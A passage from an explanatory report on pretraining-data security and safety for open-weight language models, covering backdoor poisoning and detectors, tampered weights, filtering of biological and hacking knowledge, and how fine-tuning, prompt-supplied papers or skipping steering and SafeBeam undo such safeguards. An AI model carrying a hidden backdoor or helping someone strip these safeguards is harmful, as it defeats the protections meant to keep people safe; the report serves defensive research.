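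An attacker who can download a developer's filter can practise in the same way, rewriting a document until the filter accepts it and only then posting it online. Zingg and colleagues cite several studies in which attackers who knew the filtering method got poison past it. They regard this as a particular concern for open-weight models, because data filtering is one of the few safeguards that anyone holding the weights cannot easily undo. (The next section takes up the filtering of dangerous knowledge.)

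Keeping the filter secret gives only partial protection. If the corpus is public, an attacker can compare it with the raw web crawl and work out roughly what the filter removes. Secrecy also hides mistakes like those the C4 audit found in Google's word filter.

A developer could separate the two purposes by publishing the filters that decide which subjects, languages and styles enter the corpus, and keeping an additional check for signs of poison private. Outsiders could still examine the choices that affect what the model learns, and an attacker would have no copy of the private check to test poisoned data against. The public would have to trust the developer about that check, though an independent auditor could inspect it in confidence.

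### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

Another approach examines the finished model instead of its training data. Models tend to memorise poisoned examples, so one scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, has the model write without a prompt and looks for fragments of the trigger in the output.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of that idea on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely written texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The researchers' scoring method ranked the text second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. An investigator might have followed it up as a clue or dismissed it as chance. The test covered only one backdoor, and this kind of scanner may do better when the model has memorised the trigger more strongly.

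A backdoor is much easier to detect for someone who already knows its trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports experiments on models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. The researchers could distinguish prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly by examining the models' internal activity. The internal features that responded to the trigger did not always control the change of language, but switching off certain other features could suppress it. Such methods could help to disable a backdoor once it has been found, but they do not solve the problem of finding one.

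Zingg and colleagues report that several detectors have worked in tests, some using the model's weights and others only its answers, but that they often miss poison that has no trigger. Mathematicians have also shown that whoever controls training can, in principle, plant a backdoor that nobody can detect, even with full access to the weights. Other theoretical work describes a wrapper that removes some kinds of poisoning without detecting them first, but this is still far from a general repair for language models.

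Public weights let independent researchers run all these detectors, even if the developer hasn't published the training data. The developer of a closed model can run them too, but outsiders can use only the ones that work from the model's answers.

### Tampered copies and malicious code

An attacker can trick people into downloading a tampered copy of an open-weight model from an imitation website, without touching the training data. Publishing weights creates this risk, because an attacker cannot pass off an altered copy of a model that was never available to download.

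Users can detect a tampered copy by comparing its hash with the developer's official one, but Zingg and colleagues observe that not everybody knows to do this or does it regularly. Many people also download versions that someone else has compressed or fine-tuned. Those files legitimately differ from the original, so the developer's hash cannot show whether they are safe, and users have to trust whoever made them.

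Models often come with short programs that load the weights or the training data. Researchers have found malicious ones on Hugging Face, which can attack the computer they run on even if the model itself is harmless. The analogy with open-source software holds here because the code is short and people wrote it to be readable, so a reviewer can see what it will do before running it.

Code review can also expose a subtler attack, in which someone working for the developer manipulates a model by changing the selection or order of its training data. Each document might look harmless, but the program that feeds the documents to the model contains evidence of the attack. Reviewers can find this evidence if the developer publishes the program, although they would still need proof that the developer actually used that program.

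### What openness and curation each contribute

Most of these defences are curation or ordinary security work, which a developer can do in private. Publishing the data lets other people work on it too, sometimes including the attacker.

| Defence | What a developer can do in private | What publication adds |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted sources | Leave out sites that strangers can edit | Outsiders can question the choices, and attackers learn where to post |
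| Fixed copies and hashes | Keep its own copy and check it for changes | Other developers can confirm that they have the same files |
| Provenance records | Remove everything from a compromised site | Outsiders can find other models that used the same text |
| Filters | Reject suspicious documents | Outsiders can find mistakes, and attackers can practise |
| Backdoor detectors | Scan the weights before release | Independent researchers can repeat the scan if the weights are public |
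| Code review | Have colleagues check the code | Anyone can check it |

How a dataset is published also affects its security. The attack through lapsed domains worked because dataset makers had published links to their images, without hashes, instead of the images themselves, so an attacker knew which domains to buy. Keeping the list secret would have been more secure against this attack because it would have hidden the targets, as would publishing a full copy of the images, which would have left nothing to replace.

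Zingg and colleagues conclude that open data and weights currently do not meaningfully help people detect poisoned models, and that the effect of an open pipeline is unclear. That seems right for a small, well-hidden attack that nobody has noticed. But they undervalue what people can do with a public corpus after an attack is discovered, and research such as the Pythia experiments, whose lessons also apply to closed models. Nobody appears to have measured whether open corpora contain less poison than closed ones, and doing so would require the closed corpora's owners to cooperate.

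## Whether removing dangerous knowledge from the data makes open models safer

As well as filtering out text planted by attackers, some developers remove genuine text that they don't want a model to learn from, such as laboratory methods that could help someone make a biological weapon. This filtering matters most for open-weight models, because few other safeguards keep working once outsiders have the weights.

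### Refusing and not knowing

A company that runs a closed model can screen requests and answers. The developer of an open-weight model can publish its screening filters along with the weights, but anyone who runs the model can switch them off (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

After an open model is released, its only safeguards are those trained into its weights. The usual one is refusal training, but a model that refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus still has what it learned about viruses in pretraining. A little fine-tuning can make it answer. Researchers have also tried to suppress the knowledge itself after pretraining, with methods known as unlearning. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues report in *Deep Ignorance* (2026) that attackers can consistently undo these methods within several hundred steps of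 fine-tuning.

Filtering the pretraining data should make the attacker's job harder. If a model was not trained on a subject, the attacker has to find material on it and use fine-tuning to teach the model from scratch. *Deep Ignorance* is probably the most detailed public test of this idea. Researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford released the first version in August 2025.

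### A keyword search and a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public test of about 1,200 multiple-choice questions, instead of real weapons information. Experts wrote the questions about biology that someone would need while developing a weapon but that does little harm by itself. The test comes with 24,453 documents, mostly scientific papers, on the same subjects. The team calls this material "proxy" knowledge, and because it is fairly harmless, they could publish their models and results.

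Their filter has two stages:

1. A program searches every document for about 6,000 terms that are typical of the proxy papers. (The team had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, extract the terms.) A document with fewer than two of them stays in the corpus.
2. A classifier reads the other documents and estimates how likely each one is to contain proxy knowledge. It removes those above a set threshold. The team trained it on 198,184 labelled documents, including ordinary biology papers, so that it would learn the difference.

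Suppose the list contains "pathogen" and "aerosol". A soup recipe has neither word, so it passes without going to the classifier. A hospital leaflet about coughing and a paper on how a virus might spread more easily through the air each contain both words, so they go to the classifier, which should keep the leaflet and reject the paper.

The keyword search needs little computing power and lets about 92 percent of the pretraining documents through, so the classifier only has to check the rest. According to *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's plain-language account of the research, the pipeline processed more than 400 million documents in about a day and a half on 80 H100 processors. This added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

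### How small error rates add up

Dangerous documents are rare, so even an accurate filter throws out mostly harmless ones. Take a corpus of 1,000,000 documents, of which 1,000 are dangerous. Suppose the filter has a recall of 95 percent, meaning that it catches 95 percent of the dangerous documents, and wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless ones:

dangerous documents left = 1,000 × 0.05 = 50

harmless documents discarded = 999,000 × 0.05 = 49,950

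Fewer than 2 percent of the discarded documents are dangerous. A second filter that rereads only the flagged documents can rescue most of the harmless ones, but it also lets some dangerous ones back in. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first filter, the totals are:

| | First filter only | Both filters |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous documents left | 50 | about 98 |
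| Harmless documents discarded | 49,950 | about 2,500 |

Whether it is worse to filter too much or too little depends on how much removing harmless text reduces a model's performance. EleutherAI found that the effect was surprisingly small. The keyword search alone removed nearly a tenth of the data but hardly changed most benchmark scores, so the team came to see filtering too little as the more common problem.

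The dangerous documents that the filter misses could matter more. At the rates in the example, a corpus of 400 million documents would contain 20,000 dangerous ones after the first filter. The 250-document experiment showed that a model can learn a simple trigger from very few examples. Learning a laboratory technique presumably takes more, but Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering.

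A filter based on English technical terms would probably also miss dangerous papers in Russian or Chinese, a serious gap for a multilingual corpus like that of Apertus. A developer may discover only after months of pretraining that a filter failed, and would then have to start again.

### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models with Pythia's architecture. They trained each one on 500 billion tokens of DCLM, a public web corpus, and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data with more scientific text. One model got the unfiltered data. For the "strong filter" model, the team deleted every document that the keyword search flagged, which removed 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of the midtraining documents. The "weak filter" model got the same filtered pretraining data, but the team used the classifier on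 the midtraining data and so deleted only 4.96 percent of it.

The classifier therefore affected only the last eleventh of training for one type of model. Most of the filtering in the experiment was keyword search, similar to Google's word filter for C4, except that it removed documents with at least two listed terms rather than one.

The team tested the models on multiple-choice and "cloze" versions of the WMDP-Bio questions. In the multiple-choice version, the model sees all four answers and picks one. A model can sometimes do this without knowing biology, because wrong answers may be worded differently from right ones. In the cloze version, the researchers present each answer separately and compare how probable the model finds each one as a continuation of the question. The filtered models scored about as well as random guessing on the cloze version. On the multiple-choice version they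 scored lower than the unfiltered model, as intended, but a post-training method called circuit breaking lowered scores further. Circuit breaking trains a model to scramble its internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up.

Scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading did not clearly fall overall, although EleutherAI mentions a slight drop on MMLU for the strong filter. The models differed only in their data, so the filter must have caused the difference in biological knowledge.

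However, average benchmark scores would not reveal every kind of damage, such as the dialect bias of Google's C4 filter. An audit like the one that found that bias could check whether the biology filter removed, for example, most public-health advice for farmers. Outsiders could attempt such an audit because the base corpus is public and the team released its code.

The experiment was also small by 2026 standards. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model answered about half of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, and did not train the models to follow instructions. A multiple-choice score is only a rough guide to whether a model could help someone in a laboratory.

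### Teaching the knowledge back

The team then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on the WMDP papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The team says this was more than any comparable study had tried. The models with circuit breaking soon scored as well on the test as the unfiltered model. The filtered models also improved, but after 10,000 steps they still scored noticeably lower.

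Circuit breaking's effect quickly wore off even when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, while the same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' scores on the biology test. Filtering's durability is an advantage for open-weight models, since most people who fine-tune them have harmless purposes and may not notice that they have removed a safeguard.

EleutherAI describes the result as tamper resistance and counts a filtered model as resistant if it still performs worse than the unfiltered one. It does not expect filtering to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data. Casper was less careful in a University of Oxford statement, saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The filtered models did learn some of the missing biology from fine-tuning.

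Computing power would not hold an attacker back for long. The approximation used earlier for retraining costs gives, for a model of this size:

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3.05 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

One H100 processor could do that in about nine hours, for less than $20 at the same rental price. O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone who can run 100 steps can run several thousand more at little extra cost. They think good data is the more likely obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and collecting truly dangerous material would take rarer expertise. They also say nobody yet understands well how an attacker's success depends on the effort put into the data.

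Filtering therefore protects best against people who lack both the documents and the training to recognise them. A government weapons programme would have both.

### Publishing what the filter removed

If the defence depends on attackers lacking the data, it conflicts with one of the main benefits of open data, which is outside scrutiny. The C4 audit showed that outsiders need the discarded pages to judge a filter properly. But when a developer filters out dangerous knowledge, publishing the discarded pages would give attackers an already sorted collection for fine-tuning.

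Better filters make this worse because a larger share of what they discard is dangerous. In the example with 1,000,000 documents, fewer than 2 percent of the documents the first filter discards are dangerous. The second filter discards only about 3,400 documents, and more than a quarter of them are dangerous.

Keeping the removed pages private may not help much, since an attacker can identify them by comparing the published corpus with the raw crawl. The pages were already public, but without that comparison an attacker would have to find them among hundreds of millions of others.

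EleutherAI avoided this problem by filtering out a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. A fully open developer who wanted to remove real hazards would need another solution, perhaps letting an independent auditor inspect the discarded pages in confidence. An open-weight developer with a private corpus doesn't have this problem, so in this case, publishing the training data could make a model easier to misuse.

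### Weaker results at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic published a filtering study, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, in the same month as EleutherAI. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They first compared six ways of recognising it, from a list of names to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions. Sonnet did best on a set of test documents, with an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines the share of harmful documents that are flagged with the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and 1 is perfect.) Running Sonnet over an entire corpus would have cost too much, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned model that scored 0.94.

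Chen and colleagues also tried filtering with the small model and Sonnet in sequence, which should have been more accurate. But the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on questions about weapons than a model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that their test documents were too unlike real web pages because language models had written them. A filter's score on test documents can be misleading, so the surest way to learn what a filter does is to train a model on the data it lets through.

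With the small model alone as the filter, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent, so they calculated the share of knowledge that remained as:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filter cut the model's accuracy above chance by a third, with no significant loss on the other tests. But that margin was small, and the drop amounts to about three more wrong answers in every hundred. A stricter threshold would have lowered accuracy further, but it would also have weakened the model's other knowledge, mainly of ordinary chemistry and biology. Chen and colleagues left it to future research to measure how much of the lost accuracy fine-tuning could restore.

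*Deep Ignorance* may have found a larger effect partly because its filter was less precise and deliberately removed too much, and partly because its unfiltered model had more knowledge, leaving more room for a reduction. Neither study establishes what the trade-off would be in a model of current size.

OpenAI's experience was less encouraging. The company filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025, to remove harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge, according to documentation quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). But Casper and colleagues report that Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI found one form of filtering ineffective when applied to gpt-oss. Kyle O'Brien, one of *Deep Ignorance*'s two lead authors, has called this a negative result and finds it hard to reconcile with the positive ones.

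Casper and colleagues think a filter's success may depend on how developers build it. They cannot say more because developers seldom report how much data they removed or how much computing power they used for filtering. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large companies could easily do such research but are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. This lack of transparency directly harms security, because other developers cannot learn from failed filters that nobody describes.

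### Filtering words instead of documents

Filtering whole documents is imprecise. An article about the history of a port may include two sentences on how a disease spread through it, and the filter has to either keep those sentences or delete the entire article. Models can learn a good deal from such fragments. GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English web pages in 2019, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in those pages.

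Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried filtering out individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and wanted their models to stay good at biology. A classifier labelled each token in the corpus as medical or not. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them in the input. Either method would leave the article about the port intact except for its medical passage.

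They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens did less damage to biology than filtering documents. To express the strength of the effect, they worked out how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one:

slowdown = computing used for the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model would need

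For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with placeholders. After some training on question formats, the filtered models did about as well as guessing on two medical exams. When asked ordinary health questions, the token-filtered models gave correct answers a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, and their answers were much less coherent. They did as well as before on tests of other subjects.

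The slowdown increased with model size, which is encouraging because developers would want to use the method on much larger models. But even with a slowdown of 7,000, a large model would still have some knowledge of medicine. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus model took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to pretrain. Dividing that by 7,000 gives 9 × 10²⁰, about a twenty-fifth of what each model in *Deep Ignorance* needed. A filtered model the size of Apertus would therefore know roughly as much medicine as a small unfiltered one, or less if the slowdown keeps growing.

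Rathi and Radford also found that models with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. This answers a general objection to filtering, that a model that knows nothing about a dangerous subject might fail to recognise it and so fail to refuse. The filtered models were also ten times as resistant to fine-tuning attacks as a model treated with a leading unlearning method. The next section covers filtering for tone and values, such as removing insults, which has had more mixed effects on refusals.

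Medicine is a much larger subject than biological weapons, and text about it is easier to find and label. The models were also far too small to be tested for actual dangerous abilities, as Rathi and Radford acknowledge.

### Models of DNA

Some developers of biological models use a similar safeguard. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, was trained on DNA sequences instead of text and can generate new ones. The institute published the model's weights, code and training data, but it left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants, out of that data. As a result, the model is poor at predicting these viruses' sequences.

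Genetic databases record which organism each sequence came from, so Evo 2's developers could exclude a whole class of viruses without relying on a classifier to recognise it. But attackers can use the same databases, so they don't face the shortage of data that protects a filtered language model. Black, Hanke and colleagues showed in 2025 that fine-tuning on viral sequences could restore some of the capability Evo 2 lacked. Against anyone with the skill to fine-tune a model, leaving data out seems to be a weaker defence for genetic models than for language models.

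### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model can use information it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt or the model can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new questions, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of papers on proxy subjects. The questions were hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone with the abstract. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstract, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when they were given it.

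Circuit breaking helped here because it disrupts how the model processes the subject, wherever the information comes from. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted answering even when the prompt contained the answer, and held up better across the other attacks than models with only one safeguard. But when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the supplied text, every defence they tested failed. This is unsurprising, since fine-tuning removes the circuit breaking and the text supplies the information that filtering removed.

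For a closed model, the ability to use information supplied in the prompt can be an advantage. EleutherAI suggests that a company could train a model without dual-use biology, keep that material in a separate database, and open the database only to users it trusts, such as vaccine researchers. But a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot control what people put in the prompt.

This weakness matters more the more a model can help someone who already has the right documents. In 2025 O'Brien thought a model would add little, because a person who can search for a paper can also read it. That view was reasonable for chatbots that mainly answered questions, but it is less convincing for a model that can plan a project from a stack of papers and correct the user's mistakes along the way.

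### Hacking and ordinary programming

Knowledge about biological weapons is well suited to filtering, because few people need it and the relevant papers use a distinctive vocabulary. Hacking is much harder to separate from useful skills. To attack a program, a model has to read code closely, notice a mistake and work out what would happen if someone exploited it, and a programmer needs most of the same skills to fix that mistake. For this reason, Casper and colleagues list offensive hacking and defensive security as an open question for filtering.

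AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI has since removed hacking-related material from the training corpus and reinforcement learning environments of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight model, while keeping material on general programming. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

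Moonshot also trained a similar version without these cuts and gave both an internal test, in which a model has to find and exploit flaws in real software. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores of two other open-weight models on the same test:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
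| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but it is still far better at hacking than its predecessor, Kimi K3. The cuts reduced its improvement over Kimi K3 from 57.2 to 47.7 percentage points, or by about a sixth.

Moonshot achieved its narrow stated aim. By its own figures, K3.1 Pro would have done better than DeepSeek's model on this test without the cuts, and did slightly worse with them. On this measure, the release did not give attackers a better open-weight model for breaking into computers than they already had. But the gap is small, and the test is Moonshot's own.

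The case is weaker evidence about filtering pretraining data than it may seem. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with a great deal of additional post-training. Leaving material out of that later training could not remove what K3 had already learned. The jump from 33.3 to 81.0 percent also shows how much a model can improve at hacking after pretraining, even without most of the obvious practice material. The gains of GLM-5.3, another open-weight model, came from post-training alone. A model that practises long programming tasks may well get better at attacking software without reading anything more about it.

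Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account of the cuts unusually frank for a product launch. Moonshot reported a score with and without the filter, which is more than most developers do and more useful than only saying that it filtered the data. Outsiders still can't check what Moonshot removed, because it didn't publish the corpus, and they can't repeat the comparison without the unfiltered version. Publishing that version would defeat the purpose of the cuts, so only an auditor with private access could repeat the comparison.

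However, outsiders can test the released model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports a test on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks in which a model must carry out a long attack. On three new ranges, K3.1 Pro did about as well as a Claude model from June 2026, which AISI treats as representative of the best closed models at the time. Neither model completed the hardest range. In July, AISI had estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, and it says the gap has broadly held. If Moonshot's cuts had greatly reduced the model's practical ability to attack networks, the gap should have widened.

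### O'Brien's reassessment

By fall 2026, O'Brien had become uneasy about how people might read *Deep Ignorance*. He still thought that filtering could keep a model from learning a subject, but he considered it insufficient for open weights because an attacker can fine-tune the model on the missing material or supply it in the prompt. The paper had reported both weaknesses. O'Brien worried that it was still too optimistic, because it focused on what filtering could achieve when it should have included stronger attempts to defeat filtering.

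He had also changed his mind about information in the prompt. He had thought it added little, but that view now seemed to him to reflect the chatbots of 2025. He pointed out that he knows how to program and still gets enormous help from a group of Claude agents that run his experiments day and night. Someone who already has the relevant papers might benefit from a capable model in the same way.

O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a while, then fail as models improve. He wants open-weight developers to invest in methods that stop a model from learning or reasoning about a dangerous subject, even after someone tampers with the weights. He describes this as an unsolved scientific problem that more of the known techniques would not fix. He was also unimpressed by Moonshot's results, and thought the headlines about reduced hacking ability obscured how small the reduction was.

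Some readers disagreed with him. One asked which companies were treating filtering as a complete solution, since developers of open models had said so little about it. The question is fair, and Moonshot's own claims were modest. Another thought that companies that advertise filtering tend to release weak models anyway, so the safeguard hardly matters. O'Brien replied that K3.1 Pro was too capable to dismiss, and AISI's results support him. A third reader had become more optimistic about filtering over time.

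An older objection may be more serious for future models. When the first version of *Deep Ignorance* came out, a reader suggested that a model with strong enough reasoning could work out the missing facts from the general chemistry and biology that the filter leaves in. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove much of that material too, or make the model worse at reasoning. Casper and colleagues also ask whether dangerous abilities can emerge from filtered data, and cite evidence that models can infer facts that no single training document states by combining hints from several.

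The existing experiments cannot show whether a more capable model could reconstruct the removed knowledge, because they used models with 6.9 billion parameters and no training in reasoning, which are poor at this. A model that has helped to prove famous theorems would be a much better test. Training filtered and unfiltered versions of such a model would cost far more than a non-profit can pay, and EleutherAI has already postponed a study of how filtering works at larger scales because it lacked the computing power.

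## How data selection changes a model's behaviour

A model that knows nothing about viruses can still insult people, help with fraud or deceive its users, so developers select data to shape conduct as well as knowledge, though often only in a general way. Reflection removed duplicates, sexual content and unnecessary personal data from the corpus for Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, but deferred filters for other specific harms until future models (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). It used post-training to teach Beam to refuse harmful requests.

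A language model learns by imitating text, so removing bad text from its pretraining data generally makes it behave better right after pretraining. But most people use models that have been trained much further, and in several experiments those models ended up less safe when developers had removed all the bad text beforehand.

### Filtering out toxic text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently selected versions of two public corpora, C4 and the Pile. To find toxic text, they used Perspective, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores a text from 0 to 1 by how likely it is to contain insults, threats, obscenity or attacks on a group. They removed every document above a chosen score.

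The strictest filter removed 39 percent of C4. A model trained on the remaining text scored an average of 52 percent lower on three tests of toxic output than a model trained on the whole corpus. It was also worse at recognising toxic text, which matters for forum moderation. Its scores were an average of 5 percent lower on four tests of identifying hateful or offensive posts. Every model had been fine-tuned on labelled posts before these tests, so fine-tuning did not fully make up for what the filter had removed.

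When Longpre and colleagues removed the least toxic 8 percent of the C4 training dataset, the model got slightly better at recognising toxic text, but its own output became 16 percent more toxic.

Milder filters gave a better trade-off between reducing toxic output and preserving the model's ability to recognise toxicity. Removing the most toxic 14 percent of the data cut toxic output by 24 percent and recognition by less than 2 percent. Filtering with Google's list of banned words, which had removed so much African American English from the original C4, worked about as well but discarded 21 percent of the data.

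Filtering for one purpose can also work against another. Removing badly written text improved the models' answers to most kinds of question, but it made their output more toxic. This may be partly because books contain a lot of both well-edited prose and swearing. That can't be the whole explanation, because removing the best-written text also made output more toxic.

These experiments measured the toxic output of base models. They leave open which of the models would have made the best-behaved chatbot.

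### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Harvard trained versions of OLMo-1B, a small model from Ai2's fully open family, on about 20 billion tokens of C4. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, which made up between 0 and 25 percent of the training data.

Their reasoning starts from how a model stores concepts. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activity, so that the activity moves further along the "toxicity" direction as a text gets more toxic. A model has to store more concepts than it has independent directions, so some of them overlap. If vᵢ is the direction for concept i, with length 1, Li and colleagues define:

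entanglement of i = the largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| for any other concept j

The product is 0 when two directions are unrelated and 1 when they are the same. Suppose the product of the toxicity and slang directions is 0.8. Pushing the model one step away from toxicity then also pushes it 0.8 of a step away from slang, and it starts to write stiffly. If the product were 0.1, the same push would hardly affect slang.

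The researchers suspected that a model represents rare concepts along directions that are poorly separated from those of other concepts. They tested this on a tiny network that had to store twelve patterns in four dimensions. A pattern that was rare in the training data began with a direction that overlapped more with the rest than other patterns' directions did, and this overlap fell towards the average as the researchers added examples of it. By this reasoning, a model trained on very little abusive text would not represent abuse separately enough for later training to remove it cleanly.

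In OLMo-1B the evidence for this mechanism is less direct. The team trained a simple classifier on the activity of each of the model's 384 attention heads (small units that pass information between tokens) to detect toxic text. Adding 4chan posts to the model's training data raised the classifiers' average accuracy by only about one percentage point. But more of them reached high accuracy, which matters because the team's main detoxification method, steering, uses only the 30 heads with the most accurate classifiers. Steering shifts the activity of those heads away from the direction associated with toxicity while the model is writing.

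The table gives the toxicity of the models' continuations of 3,000 prompts about minority groups, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan posts | 10% 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
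| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan posts started out more toxic than the model trained without them, but was less toxic after every treatment. The difference varied widely, and was under two points after ordinary fine-tuning. Once 4chan posts made up more than 10 percent of the training data, adding more made the steered models more toxic again, though still less toxic than the steered model trained without any.

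Strong steering also damaged the models, raising their error in predicting ordinary text from about 2.6 to 2.88 in the model trained without 4chan posts and to 3.23 in the model trained with them. The low toxicity score of 2.6 is therefore partly the result of worse writing. Weak steering did little damage to either model and is the fairer comparison. The team also reports that under strong steering, 38.5 percent of jailbreak attempts succeeded on the model trained with 4chan posts, compared with 46 percent on the model trained without them, but with 200 attempts per model, a gap of that size could be chance.

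Software applies steering while the model runs, so a person who downloads an open-weight model can leave steering out and would then have the more toxic of the two models. Training on pairs of answers changes the weights, so its effects would at least come with the download.

### Rewriting harmful text

Instead of keeping or deleting harmful text, a developer can rewrite it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, describe how a team mainly from Carnegie Mellon University did this for SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5, using a language model and a smaller classifier and keeping the higher score. Then they made three kinds of new text:

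- Rewritten pages: Llama 3.1 8B turned pages with scores of 1 to 3 into lessons, podcasts or conversations that explain what is harmful about the subject.
- Refusals: it turned the worst pages into dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and the other person declines and says why.
- Moral lessons: it turned those dialogues into articles of the kind found on educational websites.

In one example, the team rewrote a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the new version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that it comes from a time of racism. The printed excerpt omits the town, the year and the number of victims, although the team says that rewriting preserves the facts.

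Maini and colleagues trained a model on each mixture, gave it the same safety training, and measured the share of harmful requests with which it complied. At first, nearly every model refused nearly all of the requests. Differences appeared after the team fine-tuned the models on school mathematics. The model pretrained on raw web text then complied with 38.8 percent of the requests, and the one pretrained only on pages with a score of 0 complied with 43.8 percent. Adding the rewritten pages lowered the figure to 33.6 percent. Adding the refusals then lowered it to 25.1 percent, and adding the moral lessons lowered it to 20.0 percent.

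The team attributes the poor result with safe pages to the fact that a model trained without harmful text does not learn how to respond to it. That fits the weaker recognition of such text that Longpre and colleagues found. But filtering does not always have this effect, since Rathi and Radford's models learned to refuse medical questions better after medical text was removed.

The improvement from 38.8 to 20.0 percent is large, but more than two-thirds of it came from the refusals and the moral lessons. Much of the method may therefore be early, extensive refusal training. The mathematics test measures accidental damage, not how well the model would resist deliberate fine-tuning on harmful answers.

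SafeLM's headline figure is even lower, at 8.4 percent. To reach it, the team scattered a warning tag through unsafe passages during pretraining. When the model generates text, a search procedure called SafeBeam compares several continuations and drops the half most likely to lead to the tag. As with steering, anyone who runs the model on their own computer can avoid SafeBeam by using ordinary software.

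Rewriting makes a corpus harder to audit in one respect, because the text no longer matches anything on the web and a reader cannot tell what the original said. It helps that the team released its classifier and rewritten data. The team also proposes that every dataset come with a "safety report card" that gives the distribution of safety scores and the frequency of harmful phrases in 14 categories. It counted the phrases with infini-gram, the search index described earlier.

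### When to introduce the rewritten text

Maini's team used the new data from the start of pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers tested whether that was the best time to introduce it. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each, adding the rewritten pages, refusals and lessons at the start, after 20 percent of the tokens, after 60 percent, or never. Until then, each model trained only on safe pages.

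With ordinary text generation, the models that started on the new data after 20 or 60 percent of pretraining were the safest, both before and after safety training. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the model that started on it at 20 percent did best. The model that saw only safe pages throughout was the least safe of the base models, which repeats the earlier finding. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning worked best, presumably because the model then had the most time to learn what the warning tag meant.

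Sam and colleagues guess that a model may need a general grasp of language before it can absorb lessons about harm, and that earlier lessons produce only shallow rules. Models that started on the new data earlier also saw more of it in total, so timing and quantity changed together. However, the team points out that models trained on more of the data were not always safer, so quantity alone is unlikely to explain the results.

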